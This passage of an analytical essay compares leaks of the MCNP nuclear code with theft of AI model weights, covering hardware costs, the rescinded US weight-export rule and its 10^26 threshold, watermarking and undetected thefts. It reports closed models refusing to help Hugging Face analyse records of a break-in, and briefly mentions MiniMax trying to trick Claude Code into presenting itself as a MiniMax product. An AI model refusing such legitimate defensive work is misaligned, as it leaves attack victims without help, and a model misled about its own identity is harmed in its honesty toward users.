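OpenMC made a leaked copy of MCNP less valuable because anyone could download a program that did much of the same work. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, likewise make stolen weights less valuable. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

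*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, after Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused to help analyse records of the break-in at the company. The closed models' safeguards had blocked the victim of an attack, much as MCNP's licensing rules block students with harmless projects. The Purdue engineers who tired of waiting for Oak Ridge's software wrote their own, while Hugging Face could use a substitute that already existed.

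Weights also lose their advantage much faster than a transport code does. The Iranian rubber study of 2024 used a 2008 version of MCNP, which was good enough. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months and a thief steals a model three months after its release, the thief has three months before anyone can download something equally good. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of AI models, grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it covers as in the two years before.

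A thief who takes a model before its release would get a longer lead. An old model also stays as capable as it was when a better one appears. If it can find dangerous flaws in software this year, it can still do so next year, although defenders may have fixed many of them by then. A stolen model therefore loses more value for a commercial competitor, who needs to be ahead, than for someone who only needs a model good enough for a particular attack.

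Hardware limits who can use a stolen model. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) times the space each one takes. Developers of closed models rarely disclose how many parameters they have, so the last row of the table is an assumption.

| Model | Parameters | Space for each | Memory for the weights | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA, compressed | 7 billion | Half a byte | 3.5 GB | A laptop |
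| Largest LLaMA | 65 billion | 2 bytes | 130 GB | Two data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| Assumed frontier model | 1 trillion | 1 byte | 1,000 GB | At least 13 such chips |

In practice the frontier model would need more chips, because each conversation also takes up memory. At an assumed $30,000 each, 16 chips would cost $480,000, not including servers. A defence ministry could easily afford that, but most university departments could not. Running thousands of conversations at once, as the model's owner does, would cost far more.

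MCNP spread to hospitals, medical schools and ordinary physics departments in Iran because anyone with a computer could use it. Stolen frontier weights would probably not spread like that. Their users would mostly be governments, large companies and well-funded criminals, and a private researcher would do better to download an open-weight model.

### The US rule on closed weights

The United States briefly had a rule for model weights that resembled Part 810. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the bureau's summary, the rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world if training had taken 10^26 or more operations, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Open-weight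 models were exempt.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that a senior Commerce official told enforcement staff not to enforce it.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. The Commerce Department sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

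The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the old rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the old rule "has never been enforced". The rescission also removed 4E091, the export classification for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

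So in December 2026 MCNP is, on paper, more tightly controlled than the weights of a frontier AI model. Part 810 covers every version of MCNP, but no equivalent standing rule names model weights. The embargo on Iran still applies to exports in general, and the June order shows that the Commerce Department can demand a licence for a particular model at a few hours' notice. A company can't plan for such an order because it can't read the terms in advance, as an MCNP user can.

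The November rule controls computing power instead. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule would hinder a Chinese company that wanted to train a large model abroad, but it would do little to stop somebody from running stolen weights, since the model in the table above needs fewer than 20 chips.

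Any future licensing of weights may also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free speech protections either way. The free speech issue matters most for open-weight models, because a licence requirement would stop developers from publishing the weights without one.

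### Why 10^26 operations would miss most Claude models

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training needs 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens would need about 10^26 operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 29,000 chips would finish this training in about 100 days.

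The officials who chose this threshold wanted to catch the most capable models. The amount of training was a reasonable guide to capability in January 2025, but it has become a worse one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the article as saying that many of them used "considerably less".

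If the 2025 rule were in force today, Anthropic could therefore send the weights of most of these models abroad without a licence under that rule. The models have improved because the company found better ways to train them, which a threshold based on training operations doesn't measure. Part 810 avoids this problem for MCNP because it covers the program regardless of what computer it runs on or how efficient it becomes.

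If better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. By early 2027, the rule would need a threshold of about 10^25 to cover the same levels of ability that 10^26 covered when it came out.

Anthropic has proposed almost exactly that change. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and argued that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more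 than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This expected effect on Anthropic makes its proposal more credible, although on the assumption above the threshold would need another revision in about two years.

The old threshold might still have caught the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 operations. If the rule had missed ten lesser models but caught those two, it would have achieved much of its purpose.

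BackslashN worried more broadly that it will be harder to limit dangerous AI by monitoring large computer clusters if smaller ones are enough. The November rule has the same problem, because every improvement in training methods makes the permitted number of chips more useful. At the speed assumed above, 760 H100 chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about one year to perform 10^25.

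### Recovering weights that have escaped

Meta tried to remove LLaMA from the internet by sending takedown requests to websites. This may have made the files harder to find for a while, but people who had downloaded them kept them. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to the company to ask how the leak had happened. The next month Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially, so there was little point in chasing the old copies.

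Mistral made little effort to contain the Miqu leak. Its CEO, Arthur Mensch, suggested, apparently as a joke, that the person who uploaded the model might consider crediting the company. The model was already several months old, and Mistral released a better one in February 2024.

These two cases support the fourth prediction, but they also show why recovery may matter less for weights than for MCNP. An owner that can't retrieve an unauthorized copy of a model can often make it obsolete by releasing a better one. Los Alamos releases new versions too, but it took five years to get from MCNP6.2 to MCNP6.3, and an Iranian laboratory can keep using MCNPX for decades.

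Leaked weights may be easier to trace than leaked copies of MCNP. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file. If a developer puts a different mark in every copy it hands out, it can tell whose copy leaked, unless the thief finds and removes the mark. RSICC's list of recipients isn't enough to identify whose copy of MCNP leaked. A watermark won't bring the weights back, but it could deter a customer's employee from leaking them.

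### Thefts that nobody announces

Most of what outsiders know about MCNP in Iran comes from Iranian scientists who named the program in their papers. Users of stolen frontier weights would have much less reason to disclose what they were using. University physicists need publications and must describe their methods, whereas an intelligence service doesn't publish, and a company that had stolen a competitor's model would present it as its own.

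The known leaks closely fit the fifth prediction. The public learned about LLaMA and Miqu because the people who leaked them posted them for everyone. A quiet theft would leave no such evidence. If outsiders hear of one quiet theft in ten, and three have taken place, the chance that they have heard of none is 0.9^3, or about 73%. A lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe.

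Copying through a hosted model is different, because the owner handles every request. The US agencies could list which American models each Chinese company had allegedly used, down to the version, even though the companies had taken steps to hide. They also described MiniMax's attempts to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. None of this depended on the copiers publishing a paper. If the same companies had stolen the weights and run them in their own data centres, the American developers would have had no requests to examine.

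A stolen model might still be recognizable from its answers. People identified Miqu this way, and a company that sold a stolen model to the public would run the same risk. But distillation makes this evidence ambiguous, since a model trained on Claude's answers will also sound like Claude. An analyst who noticed the resemblance would have to work out whether the company had taken the weights, trained on the answers, or just used web pages containing a lot of Claude's writing.
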